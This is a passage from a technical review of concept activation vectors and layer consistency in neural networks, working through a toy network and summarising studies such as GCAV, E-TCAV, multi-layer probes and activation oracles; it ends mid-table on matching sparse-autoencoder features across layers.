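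Part of the contradiction comes from how TCAV counts. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that zero and negative sensitivities both add nothing to the score. With real examples, the layer-2 vector would vary a little from one run to the next, perhaps $(1, 0.01)$ and then $(1, -0.01)$, and the score would jump between 1 and 0. Collecting more examples makes the vector more precise but leaves the sign of the sensitivity random. Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth function that gives 0.5 when the sensitivity is zero. That would correct the misleading "against" at layer 2 to "no effect", but the two layers would still disagree.

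The vector is also part of the problem, because a classifier's weights describe how to read the concept, which can differ from how the activations change when the concept changes. Adding $(1, 0)$ at layer 2 raises the first number and leaves $s + c$ unchanged. Producing that change from layer 1 requires adding $(1, -1)$, which raises $c$ and lowers $s by the same amount. So the layer-2 vector pushes towards "more stripes and less grass", and the two effects cancel in the output.

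The difference of means avoids this. At layer 1, the average activation is $(1, 0)$ with the concept and $(-1, 0)$ without it. At layer 2, the averages are $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. Halving the differences gives the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, and the output's derivative is 1 along both. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) explains why the two methods differ in general. A classifier is trained to find the direction that best separates the two groups, while the paper's alternative, a "pattern-based" CAV, is the direction that best explains the activations given the labels. For yes-or-no labels, that direction is the difference of means.

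### Layer consistency and when it can hold

Nicolson and colleagues state exactly what it would take for two vectors to have the same effect. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns layer 1's activation $a_1$ into layer 2's activation $a_2$. The vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are layer consistent if, for every input,

$$f(a_1 + v_1) = a_2 + v_2.$$

Everything after layer 2 then receives the same numbers whichever vector the researcher adds. When the equation fails, the consistency error measures by how much:

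$$\text{error} = \lVert f(a_1 + v_1) - (a_2 + v_2) \rVert$$

In the toy network, $f(p, q) = (p,\ p + q)$. Adding $(1, 0)$ at layer 1 therefore always adds $(1, 1)$ at layer 2, which is the difference-of-means vector there. The table compares the two recipes and includes the cosine similarity of the vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| | Maximum-margin classifier | Difference of means |
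|---|---|---|
| Vector at layer 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Vector at layer 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Output derivative at layers 1 and 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| TCAV score at layers 1 and 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Consistency error | 1 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.71 |

The chain rule connects consistency to TCAV. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$ at a given input, the sensitivities at the two layers differ by

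$$S_1(x) - S_2(x) = \nabla h_2 \cdot (J v_1 - v_2).$$

The class score is equally sensitive to $v_1$ and $v_2$ whenever $f$ carries $v_1$ to $v_2$. The two sensitivities can also be equal when it does not, provided the class score does not depend on the mismatch. In the toy network, the mismatch for the classifier is $(1,1) - (1,0) = (0,1)$. This is the only direction the output depends on, so the sensitivities differ.

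Nicolson and colleagues prove that a smooth $f$ has layer-consistent vectors only if it can be written as

$$f(a) = M a + b + g(a), \qquad \text{where } g(a + v_1) = g(a) \text{ and } M v_1 \neq 0.$$

Here $M$ is a fixed matrix, $b$ is a fixed list of numbers, and $g$ is a function that repeats with every full step of $v_1$. Such an $f$ works with $v_2 = M v_1$, because adding $v_1$ to $a$ changes $Ma$ by $M v_1$ and leaves the other two terms unchanged. Their proof of the converse uses derivatives, but there is a shorter one. We can pick any matrix with $M v_1 = v_2$ and define $g(a) = f(a) - Ma$. By consistency, adding $v_1$ to $a$ changes $f$ by $v_2$. It changes $Ma$ by the same amount, so $g$ does not change.

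A real network is unlikely to have this form. Most layers have a step between them such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Adding 1 to an entry of 2 raises ReLU's output by 1, but adding 1 to an entry of −3 leaves the output at zero. Because the same change has different effects on different inputs, no single $v_2$ can match it on all of them. A sigmoid has the same problem because its output changes most for inputs near zero and hardly at all for very large or very negative ones.

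In theory, $f$ can satisfy the equation without being linear along the concept vector, but only if its periodic part repeats exactly along that vector, and Nicolson and colleagues see little reason to expect that. The length of a concept vector is also arbitrary. If the equation must hold for steps of every length along $v_1$, the periodic part can't vary in that direction, and $f$ has to be linear along it.

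For most pairs of layers, it is therefore more useful to measure the error and compare it with the error for a meaningless vector than to require exact agreement.

### Cosine similarity in language models

Researchers often compare concept vectors from different layers of a language model by their cosine similarity, because the residual stream has the same number of dimensions at every layer. The toy network shows that this can overstate or understate how similar the vectors' effects are. Its classifier vectors are identical but have different effects, and its difference-of-means vectors have the same effect despite being 45 degrees apart.

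In real models, the directions change with depth. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared steering vectors with their counterparts at other layers in four models of 28 to 34 layers. The similarity was about 0.5 for vectors two layers apart and close to that of random directions for vectors eight layers apart. Vectors from one recipe, labelled "risk-persona", were an exception, with a similarity of about 0.4 to 0.5 even at 14 to 16 layers apart.

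*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) found slower drift, with similarities of 0.88 to 0.90 between adjacent layers. Vectors for pseudo-concepts drifted at the same rate, which suggests that the drift comes from the residual stream in general rather than from the concepts. The concepts' relations to one another hardly changed. The table of similarities between all pairs of concepts at one layer matched the table at another with a score of 0.98 to 0.99.

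If most of the drift is common to all concepts, a single linear map should be able to undo it. The same study fitted such a map between two layers on 75% of the concept vectors and used it to predict the rest. For layers four apart, the predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.91 with the actual vectors, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 when the vectors were assumed to stay the same. The map corresponds to $M$ in the theorem, and its success on new concepts suggests that much of the change between nearby layers is close to linear.

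The study used the same texts at every layer, so chance features of the sample carry over from layer to layer and can make both results look better, a limitation noted in the paper. The map also matches directions without testing their effects. A predicted vector with a similarity of 0.9 to the real one could still miss the part that affects later layers. This happens in the toy classifier even though its two vectors have a similarity of 1.

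### How inconsistent real vectors are

Nicolson and colleagues measured effects directly in two networks. One was a small six-layer network they trained on Elements, a dataset they designed. Each Elements image contains four objects, each with a colour, a shape and a texture, and the classes are combinations such as "striped triangles". The other network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs.

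For each pair of layers, they added a small multiple of the concept vector at both, about 1% of the typical length of an activation, and computed the consistency error. They compared it with the errors of:

- an optimised vector at the second layer, adjusted to make the error as small as possible
- a projected vector, made by feeding the first layer's vector itself through $f$
- a vector trained on random images, and a purely random direction

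The vectors for "striped" in ResNet-50 had smaller errors than the random vectors, so the layers share something about the concept. But they had larger errors than the optimised vector, so the usual training does not find the best available match. Even the optimised vector had an error above zero. It is a kind of average of the shifts that the first vector produces on different inputs, and because those shifts vary, no vector at the second layer could remove the remaining error. Changing the length of the second vector made no substantial difference.

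Nicolson and colleagues suspect that different layers represent different components of a concept. They generated images that strongly match the "car" vector at successive layers of ResNet-50. The images for earlier layers contained many box-like shapes but no recognisable cars, while those for later layers contained whole sections of cars. This evidence is suggestive, but interpretations of such images depend a good deal on how the images are made and who is looking at them.

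As a result, TCAV can give opposite results for the same concept at different layers. In the Elements network, shapes were readable with over 93% accuracy at every layer tested. Yet for the class "solid red squares", "cross" appeared to have a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. In ResNet-50, "striped" was readable with over 96% accuracy at every layer tested, but it appeared to have a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" only at the last one. At earlier layers, these classes seemed insensitive to it. A melanoma classifier showed a similar reversal for "ruler".

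To find out how common such conflicts are, they defined a layer consistency score for each pair of a concept and a class:

$$\text{consistency score} = \left|\,2\left(\text{share of layers with a TCAV score above the null baseline} - 0.5\right)\right|$$

The agreement score counts only layers whose TCAV score is statistically significant. If eight layers qualify and all their TCAV scores fall on the same side of the baseline, the agreement score is 1. A split of six to two gives 0.5, and an even split gives 0.

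| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of a concept and a class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs at or below 0.5 | 23% | 14% |
| Pairs at 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

If eight layers each had a direction assigned independently at random, their agreement would average 0.27, so the observed agreement is far above chance. But we would expect neighbouring layers to agree more than chance, because they share most of their activations and all of their examples. The pairs with the lowest agreement matter more for someone who plans to use only one layer. In roughly one pair in four on Elements and one in seven on ImageNet, a substantial minority of layers pointed in the opposite direction from the majority.

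### Agreement with the penultimate layer

Two ways to reduce these conflicts are to merge the layers' vectors into one, as *GCAV* (2025) does, and to compute each layer's vector differently. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach, replacing the classifier with a mean-based vector called SignalCAV, which for yes-or-no labels is again the difference of means. The goal is to save computation by using the penultimate layer (the last one before the output) as a stand-in for the layers just before it.

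The penultimate layer is convenient because nothing but a linear step follows it. The score for a class is $h(a) = w \cdot a + b$ for some fixed weights $w$, so its gradient is $w$ for every input. The sensitivity is then always $w \cdot v$, and the TCAV score has only two possible values:

$$\text{TCAV} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \cdot v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

TCAV is supposed to summarise how a whole class of inputs responds, but in some layers the inputs make no difference to the result, so one dot product can replace a computation over every image in the class. Nicolson and colleagues had already noticed this and excluded such layers from their experiments.

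Aslam and colleagues compare another layer $l$ with the penultimate layer $p$ by asking how often the two would give the same verdict. Choose a threshold between 0 and 1 and call a concept important if its TCAV score is above it. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.6, the verdicts differ for thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9 and match for all others, which is 70% of them. The agreement is this share, averaged over all $n$ concepts tested. If $T_i(l)$ is the TCAV score of concept number $i$ at layer $l$, the agreement equals 1 minus the average gap between the two layers' scores:

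$$A(l, p) = 1 - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert T_i(l) - T_i(p) \rvert$$

The experiments used three image classifiers and RoBERTa, a language model trained for the study to recognise toxic comments. RoBERTa's concepts were "insult", "obscene" and "neutral". With the mean-based vectors, RoBERTa's last five layers all had an agreement of 1.000 with the penultimate layer. With vectors from a support vector machine (SVM), a maximum-margin classifier, the agreement ranged from 0.440 to 0.697.

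Results for the image classifiers were mixed. The table shows agreement for ResNet-50, starting with the layer closest to the output. The skin-lesion network classified images as melanoma or not, and the ImageNet tests used the concept "stripes" with several animal classes.

| Layer | Skin lesions, mean-based | Skin lesions, SVM | ImageNet, mean-based | ImageNet, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1.000 | 0.762 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
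| 4.1 | 0.998 | 0.735 | 0.662 | 0.932 |
| 4.0 | 0.989 | 0.756 | 0.631 | 0.795 |
| 3.5 | 0.903 | 0.678 | 0.352 | 0.540 |
| 3.4 | 0.885 | 0.708 | 0.244 | 0.443 |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because only averaging separates layer 4.2 from the penultimate layer, and averaging is linear. The average of $Ma + b$ is $M$ times the average of $a$, plus $b$, so a linear step just multiplies the difference of means by $M$. Mean-based vectors from the same examples are therefore exactly layer consistent here, and their scores have to match. The later rows are the real test because they involve nonlinear steps, and the mean-based vectors pass it on skin lesions but fail it on ImageNet.

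In DenseNet-121, another image classifier, agreement varied erratically across layers. On photographs of faces, mean-based agreement was 0.200 at the layer nearest the output, 0.999 at the one before it and 0.529 two layers before that. One possible reason is that each DenseNet layer outputs only the features it adds, while later layers also read the features added by earlier ones. The output of any one layer may therefore contain only part of the concept.

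Aslam and colleagues suggest that the difference of means may be a worse concept vector than the SVM's on a dataset as complex as ImageNet, and they recommend using the SVM there. This is a reasonable way to save computation, but it is less helpful for validation, because someone who chooses the method that gives the highest agreement can't then cite that agreement as evidence that the vectors are right. The ImageNet tests also used only one concept, "stripes", so it is hard to know whether the dataset or the concept caused the reversal.

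### Agreement between saturated scores

Some of the highest agreement figures may provide little information about the vectors because the underlying scores are saturated at 0 or 1. For RoBERTa, this follows from the published numbers. Each mean-based vector scores exactly 0 or 1 at the penultimate layer, with a reported standard deviation of 0.000 between runs. An agreement of 1.000 with such scores is possible only if the scores at the other five layers were also 0 or 1, at least to three decimal places. Some of the image classifiers' scores are saturated too. For the concept "necktie" and the class of people who are not blond, the mean-based score was 1.000 at all fifteen layers reported across three networks, again with no variation between runs.

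A saturated score can be correct. In the toy network, the concept raises the output for every input, so 1 is the correct score at both layers. But two saturated scores are weak evidence that the vectors agree. A sensitivity of 0.001 and a sensitivity of 1,000 both count as positive, so two vectors can score 1 even if one has a million times the effect of the other. Two unrelated vectors would match half the time if their signs were random, and 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$) if 90% of all scores at each layer were 1.

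The agreement formula can also err in the opposite direction, giving a high value when no concept is involved. Vectors for random images score about 0.5 on average at every layer, so their average scores are similar across layers. If a researcher averaged over 30 random vectors at each layer, and every individual score were an independent 0 or 1, the agreement between the averages would be about 0.9. Aslam and colleagues often treat 0.75 as strong agreement, so a null baseline for this measure would be useful.

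We think the comparison between recipes still shows that some of the disagreement between layers in earlier studies was probably noise from the random negative examples. For most combinations of dataset and network, the SVM scores varied more between runs, which Aslam and colleagues attribute to the SVM's dependence on the few examples nearest its boundary. In DenseNet, for instance, the SVM score for "necktie" at one layer was 0.452 with a standard deviation of 0.340, too variable to differ significantly from chance. Noise can't be the whole explanation, though, because the toy network's two classifiers contradict each other even with perfect data.

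Reporting the sensitivities as well as their signs would help. Schnoor and colleagues suggest dividing each sensitivity by its standard deviation over repeated estimates of the vector, then applying the smooth function to the result. Under their assumptions, this gives the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. Ordinary TCAV might give a score of 1 in two cases that this method would score 0.6 and 0.99. However, the new score measures confidence in the sign, so a very small effect can still reach 0.99 with enough examples.

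### When every layer agrees on the wrong concept

A small change to the toy network produces perfect agreement on a false result. Let the output be the second number in layer 2 minus the first, which is $(s + c) - c = s$. The output now ignores $c$ completely. Suppose also that the researcher's examples are unbalanced, so that $c$ and $s$ are equal in nine cases out of ten, as when nearly all the striped animals stand on grass. Among examples with $c = +1$, the average of $s$ is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. The difference of means, again halved, is

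$$v_1 = (1,\ 0.8) \quad \text{and} \quad v_2 = (1,\ 1.8).$$

These vectors are exactly layer consistent. The output's gradient is $(0, 1)$ at layer 1 and $(-1, 1)$ at layer 2, so the sensitivity is 0.8 at both. Both layers therefore lead to the conclusion that stripes raise the output, when only the grass does. The error comes from a correlation between stripes and grass in the examples, which $f$ preserves from one layer to the next.

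The maximum-margin classifier still finds $(1, 0)$ at both layers, because all four combinations occur and their frequencies do not affect the margin. The resulting sensitivity is correctly 0 at layer 1, but it is −1 at layer 2, which wrongly indicates a negative effect.

Nicolson and colleagues found agreement of this kind in a trained network. In the ordinary version of Elements, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles" at several layers. They then trained a network on a version in which triangles could be any colour but no other shape could be red. "Red" also scored high at several layers, although colour is not part of the class definition. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it evidently did not need red to recognise them. They conclude that the network is unlikely to use red and that the high score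 comes from the overlap between the "red" and "triangle" vectors.

There is good evidence that red is unnecessary, but weaker evidence that the network ignores it. In this dataset a red object is always a triangle, so a network could treat red as extra evidence for triangles without making a mistake. Striped red squares, which never appeared in the training data, would be a better test. The example images for "red" may also be part of the problem. They used only combinations that occur in the dataset, so in this version all of them would have shown red triangles. Using more layers could not have helped, because every layer's vector came from the same images.

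Even in the ordinary version, the "red" vector had a negative similarity to the "blue" and "green" vectors, presumably because an object has only one colour. A high score for "red" can therefore partly reflect the absence of green.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) separated the concept examples from the training data more cleanly. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a particular microscope artifact, the visible edge of a lens, so it could not have learned the artifact as a shortcut. They then inserted the artifact into between 10% and 90% of the melanoma images used to test for concepts, giving correlations with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. TCAV still assigned the artifact considerable importance at each of the last two layers, whether the concept vectors came from a classifier or a difference of means. Their method, which counts only the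 variation in activations that stronger concepts and the diagnosis don't explain, assigned it less than 1%. They assume that the true importance is zero, which is plausible but not guaranteed, since a network can respond to an unfamiliar object that resembles something in its training data.

The results also include a case where layers ought to disagree. In one classifier, the artifact was present in the early layers only because it was in the image, and it had almost disappeared four layers before the output. In a second classifier, trained with the artifact in 40% of melanoma images, it remained prominent up to the output. A researcher who treated disagreement between early and late layers as a defect would miss this difference between the classifiers.

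Rane and colleagues then added a timestamp, which no classifier had seen in training, to some of the images that showed the microscope artifact, and tested the second classifier. As they varied how often the timestamp and the artifact appeared together, the timestamp's measured importance ranged from 0.5% to 11% with classifier-based vectors but stayed at about 9% with mean-based vectors. By the same reasoning, it should have been close to zero with both kinds of vector.

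## Merging several layers into one concept vector or detector

When TCAV gives different results at different layers, anyone who needs a single result has to choose a layer, often with little evidence to guide them. Merging the layers avoids this choice. *GCAV* merges an image classifier's concept vectors into one "global" vector. Researchers working on language models more often keep a vector for each layer and pool what the vectors detect. Both approaches can work better than a single layer, but it is less clear whether this is evidence that the layers represent the same concept.

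### How GCAV builds a global vector

The researchers start with ordinary CAVs, one for each combination of concept, layer and set of random images. They then train several small networks on these vectors in three stages and leave the classifier unchanged.

CAVs from different layers have different numbers of entries, so the first stage converts all of a network's CAVs into codes of the same length (4,096 numbers for two of the networks tested and 2,048 for the third). Each layer $l$ has its own autoencoder. The encoder compresses the CAV $v_l$ into a code $z_l$, and the decoder $D_l$ turns the code back into a vector for that layer. Training maximises the cosine similarity between $v_l$ and $D_l(z_l)$.

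Each autoencoder still has its own way of coding, so the seventh number at one layer has nothing to do with the seventh at another. The second stage trains a network to move all the codes into a shared space. It compares a code $z$ with a code $z^+$ for the same concept at a different layer, and with codes $z^-$ for vectors trained on nothing but random images. The training minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{\,s(z,\,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{\,s(z,\,z^+)/\tau} + \sum_{z^-} e^{\,s(z,\,z^-)/\tau}},$$

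where $s$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ controls how sharply differences in similarity count. This loss is small when $z$ is much closer to its counterpart at the other layer than to the random codes. A second term, with three times the weight, keeps each code near its original position. Other concepts never serve as $z^-$, so this loss does nothing to push "striped" away from "zigzagged".

In the third stage, an attention network weighs the aligned codes $\tilde z_l$ of all $L$ layers against one another and averages the result into a single code $z^*$, the global vector. The decoders from the first stage turn $z^*$ back into one vector per layer, and each of these has a TCAV score $s_l$. The attention network learns to minimise

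$$3\,\text{Var}(s_1, \dots, s_L) + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(1 - \cos\big(D_l(z^*),\ D_l(\tilde z_l)\big)\Big).$$

The first term is the variance of the scores across layers. The second keeps each decoded vector similar to the one decoded from that layer's own aligned code. To test the finished vector, the researchers decode it at every layer and compute the usual TCAV scores.

### Results on three image classifiers

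The experiments used GoogleNet, ResNet50V2 and MobileNetV2, all trained on ImageNet, with 50 example images per concept and ten sets of random images. The table shows scores for the class "zebra", averaged over layers, and their standard deviation.

| Concept | Network | Mean, separate vectors | Mean, merged | Deviation, separate vectors | Deviation, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | GoogleNet | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.185 | 0.042 |
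| | ResNet50V2 | 0.593 | 0.597 | 0.073 | 0.050 |
| | MobileNetV2 | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.145 | 0.017 |
| Zigzagged | GoogleNet | 0.647 | 0.503 | 0.232 | 0.027 |
| | ResNet50V2 | 0.578 | 0.597 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| | MobileNetV2 | 0.618 | 0.628 | 0.095 | 0.031 |
| Dotted | GoogleNet | 0.463 | 0.373 | 0.218 | 0.019 |
| | ResNet50V2 | 0.470 | 0.479 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| | MobileNetV2 | 0.484 | 0.408 | 0.130 | 0.021 |

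Merging reduced the standard deviation in every row, by more than 90% for "dotted" in GoogleNet but hardly at all for "zigzagged" in ResNet50V2. *GCAV* also reports a "range ratio", defined as the highest score minus the lowest, divided by the highest. TCAV scores lie between 0 and 1, so this ratio cannot exceed 1, yet several printed values do, including 1.576 for "dotted" zebras in GoogleNet before merging. Dividing by the mean score would allow such values, so the printed formula may be wrong, and the standard deviations are safer to rely on.

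### How much of the stability comes from the penalty

The third stage penalises variance across layers, so low variance afterwards is partly built in. The researchers' own checks suggest that the penalty accounts for most of it, at least for "striped" zebras in GoogleNet, where they varied the weights of the two terms:

| Weight of variance term : similarity term | Deviation across layers |
|---|---|
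| Separate vectors, no merging | 0.185 |
| 1 : 3 | 0.192 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.172 |
| 3 : 1 (the setting used) | 0.042 |

With equal weights, the merged scores were nearly as unstable as the originals. Aligning the codes without the third stage gave a deviation of 0.220, worse than leaving the vectors unchanged. When the researchers removed the terms that keep vectors close to their originals, the scores fell to about 0.5 at every layer, the value expected for a meaningless vector.

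In the toy network, a penalty of this kind can make the scores agree through a very small change to one vector. The maximum-margin vectors are $(1, 0)$ at both layers, with TCAV scores of 1 and 0. Changing the second vector to $(1,\ 0.01)$ makes both scores 1, so the variance falls to zero. The old and new vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.99995, so the similarity term hardly changes. But the first vector still becomes $(1, 1)$ when it passes through the network, and the consistency error only falls from 1 to 0.99, so the vectors' effects are almost as different as before. The shared score of 1 is correct here, but two scores of 0 would also have had zero variance.

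Stable scores can also fail to distinguish between concepts. *GCAV* treats "zigzagged" as irrelevant to zebras, yet after merging it has the same average score as "striped" in ResNet50V2 and a higher one in MobileNetV2. The separate vectors had similar averages too, so merging did not create this problem. For the class "honeycomb" in MobileNetV2, however, merging almost eliminated the difference between "honeycombed" and "stratified", whose averages went from 0.572 and 0.474 to 0.511 and 0.508. The concepts stayed well separated in GoogleNet, so the method does not always have this effect.

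### When merging is useful anyway

Someone who has to report one number per concept may still prefer a merged vector, because it removes the arbitrary choice of layer. Otherwise, a researcher could choose the layer after seeing which one gives the most convenient answer. The merged vectors also produced tidier maps of where a concept appears in an image. In the zebra example, the merged vector's map concentrated on the animal's body, while the map from separate vectors spread into the sky.

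Merging can also limit the damage from tampering. In one test, the researchers altered the example images for "dotted" so that their activations at one GoogleNet layer moved towards those of striped images. The importance of "dotted" for zebras at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96 with separate vectors, but only from 0.38 to 0.49 with the merged vector. The average over all layers rose from 0.46 to 0.75 with separate vectors and from 0.37 to 0.53 with the merged one, so the attack still had a substantial effect. The test covered one concept in one network, and the attack targeted a single layer's vector. An attacker who knew about the merging could target the merged vector instead.

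The same damping is a drawback for validation because it can hide real differences between layers, such as the fading of the microscope artifact in one of Rane and colleagues' classifiers.

### Recursive feature machines and pooled detection

A detector only has to predict whether a text shows the concept, so it can use several layers without making their vectors agree. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, built detectors of this kind for language models. They first train a recursive feature machine (RFM) on each layer separately. An RFM is a nonlinear classifier that also learns which directions in the activations matter. It predicts the label of a new activation from its similarity to the training activations, measured by

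$$K_M(a, a') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{h}\sqrt{(a - a')^{\top} M\, (a - a')}\right).$$

Here $h$ is a fixed width, and the matrix $M$ determines how much a difference in each direction counts. At first, all directions count equally. After fitting the predictor $f$, the researchers compute its gradient at each of the $n$ training activations and update the matrix:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(a_i)\, \nabla f(a_i)^{\top}$$

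They then refit the predictor with the new $M$ and repeat. Directions that strongly affect the prediction get more weight in the next round. The top eigenvectors of the final $M$ are the directions with the greatest influence, and they become the layer's concept vectors.

The concept "$c$ and $s$ agree" in the toy network shows why a layer may need more than one vector. At layer 1, the product of the two numbers is +1 when they agree and −1 when they don't. The gradient of the product $pq$ is $(q, p)$, which averages to zero over the four inputs, so the average gradient picks out no direction at all. The matrix $M$, however, comes out as

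$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which correctly gives both directions equal weight. A linear probe has only one direction to work with and gets three of the four inputs right.

Beaglehole and colleagues pool the layers by projecting the last token's activation at each layer onto that layer's concept vectors, joining the results into one list and training a final classifier on it. They also tried linear and logistic regression in place of the RFM at either step. The table compares the best pooled detector with the best single-layer one for Llama-3.1-8B on datasets of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements by a model).

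| Test | Pooled layers (accuracy, %) | Single layer (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions and answers | 93.8 | 92.8 |
| HaluEval, general (directions learned from questions and answers) | 84.6 | 82.0 |
| FAVA | 68.4 | 65.0 |
| HaluEval-Wild | 66.7 | 70.2 |

The last two rows have margins of error of three to six points, so they are weak evidence. The second row is more interesting because the directions came from a different task. In that row, pooling raised the accuracy of logistic regression from 71.0% to 81.8%.

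Pooling layers often improves detection of harmful, toxic and untruthful text, but a well-chosen single layer can do as well. F1 scores measure detection by combining the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught. On the ToxicChat dataset, pooling raised the best F1 score with Llama-3.1-8B from 0.648 to 0.729. With the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the best single layer scored slightly higher than pooling, by 0.850 to 0.847 on AgentHarm and 0.909 to 0.907 on TruthGen.

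A comparison between a pooled detector and a single-layer one depends considerably on which single layer is used. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the best layer for detecting truth in seven Qwen2.5 models was always 64 to 80% of the way through. With 100,000 labelled examples, using the best layer instead of the last cut the probe's error by 0.018 to 0.085. A pooled detector may therefore beat the last layer largely because it can use a better layer. This may be true of *Beyond the Final Layer* (2026), which pooled all layers of image models and beat standard linear probing by an average of 5.54 percentage points over 20 datasets, since standard linear probing normally reads only the last layer.

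### Activation oracles with several layers

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used activations from layers 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the model being studied, but gave the oracle only one layer's activations at a time. A multi-layer oracle receives activations from several layers at once. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) credit the idea to their co-author Niclas Luick.

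In preliminary tests with a small Qwen3 model, on seven classification tasks absent from the training data, three-layer oracles were up to 7 percentage points more accurate than the single-layer oracle, and six-layer oracles were up to 11 points more accurate, reaching 76.4%. Accuracy differed little on tasks from the training data. The largest gains came in identifying a text's language and telling singular from plural, where accuracy rose from about 60% to between 80 and 90%. Early layers may represent these properties best, so the oracle could have improved because it had access to a more suitable layer rather than because it combined several. Comparing it with single-layer oracles trained at each of the six depths would help to separate these explanations.

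In the follow-up, Bauer and colleagues found a smaller gain from combining layers. They scored oracles on a broader set of tests, adjusting the scores so that guessing gives 0. Moving from the middle layer to one at 62% depth added 0.025, and using five adjacent layers around that depth brought the total gain to about 0.05. They say that choosing one layer at about 65% depth gives most of the benefit, although in this comparison the single deeper layer gave only about half. The conference abstract of *Building Better Activation Oracles* is more negative, reporting that multi-layer oracles lowered the training loss but did not substantially improve results on later tests. Adjacent layers contain much the same information, which may be why they added less than the widely spaced layers in the preliminary tests.

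### Imposed and discovered agreement

Pooling can improve prediction without any layer having a vector for the concept. In the toy network, a detector could subtract the second number in layer 1 from the second number in layer 2:

$$(s + c) - s = c$$

The two-layer detector identifies stripes perfectly because the layers provide different information. Its direction at layer 1 represents "less grass", which by itself gives no information about stripes, and its direction at layer 2 mixes grass with stripes and gives at most 75% accuracy. Nord's *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* similarly attributes the success of pooled deception probes to directions that rotate from layer to layer.

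The merged image vectors have the opposite problem, because their training rewarded agreement between their scores. We can call this imposed agreement, as distinct from discovered agreement, in which a researcher fits a vector or probe on some layers and it also works on layers not used for fitting.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and calculated from its choices how strongly it preferred each task. They then trained linear probes at 20 depths to predict these preferences, and applied each probe to the activations of all the other layers. Probes trained from about layer 26 of 62 onwards predicted well at any other layer in that range. Probes transferred poorly between the early and late layers.

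The early layers did contain information about preferences. A probe trained at layer 2 reached a correlation of about 0.6 with the preferences on new tasks, compared with a peak of about 0.83 at layer 32. So the poor transfer shows that the model encodes preferences along different directions in early and late layers, which a pooled detector would have hidden. Gilg and colleagues describe the preference vector as a single axis that stays stable across most of the network. We would limit this claim to roughly the second half, where the probes agree even though nothing in their training required them to.

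This agreement does not by itself establish layer consistency, because a vector written into the residual stream around layer 26 and then left unchanged would produce the same pattern. The agreement also applies only to reading the concept. Steering with these vectors worked best at layer 23 and had little effect above layer 35, where the probes still agreed.

*Activation Oracles* includes a looser version of the same test. Oracles trained on layers at 25%, 50% and 75% depth classified well from layers at 33% and 66%, but much worse from layers at 0% and 10%. The paper suggests that early layers contain less of the relevant information and differ too much from the layers used in training. Training an oracle on early layers could help distinguish between these explanations, as training separate probes did for Gemma.

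When layers differ in size, a vector from one does not fit another, so the test has to change. For a merged image vector, a researcher could leave some layers out of the merging, decode the vector at an earlier layer, add it to the activations there and run the network forward. The resulting change at a left-out layer should be closer to the concept vector fitted at that layer than to vectors for other concepts. As a null baseline, the researcher could merge mismatched vectors, such as "striped" from half of the layers and "dotted" from the rest. If their scores become just as stable as those of matched vectors, the stability is not evidence that the layers share a concept.

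## Matching automatically found features from layer to layer

Features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start without labels, unlike concept vectors for "striped", which share a label across layers. A researcher who trains one SAE on layer 8 and another on layer 9 gets two lists of thousands of directions, each in an arbitrary order, and then has to decide whether feature 512 in one list matches feature 90 in the other.

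### Direction, firing and causation

An SAE feature has two vectors. The encoder vector reads the activation and sets the feature's strength. The decoder vector, multiplied by that strength, is what the feature contributes to the rewritten activation. Researchers use several tests to match features at different layers:

- Direction: the decoder vectors point nearly the same way, for instance with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
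- Firing: the features are active on the same inputs.
- Causation: changing the earlier feature changes the later one.

These tests disagree even in the toy network. Suppose the SAE for layer 1, which holds $(c,\ s)$, has a stripes feature with decoder vector $(1, 0)$ and a grass feature with decoder vector $(0, 1)$. An SAE for layer 2 could rewrite the activation exactly in two ways:

$$(c,\ s + c) \;=\; c\,(1,1) + s\,(0,1) \;=\; c\,(1,0) + (s + c)\,(0,1)$$

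Strengths can't be negative, so each direction also needs an opposite for negative values. One dictionary contains stripes and grass, while the other contains stripes and a mixture, $s + c$, which is positive only when stripes and grass are both present.

| Layer 1 feature | Layer 2 feature | Cosine similarity | Layer 2 feature also active | Raising the first raises the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
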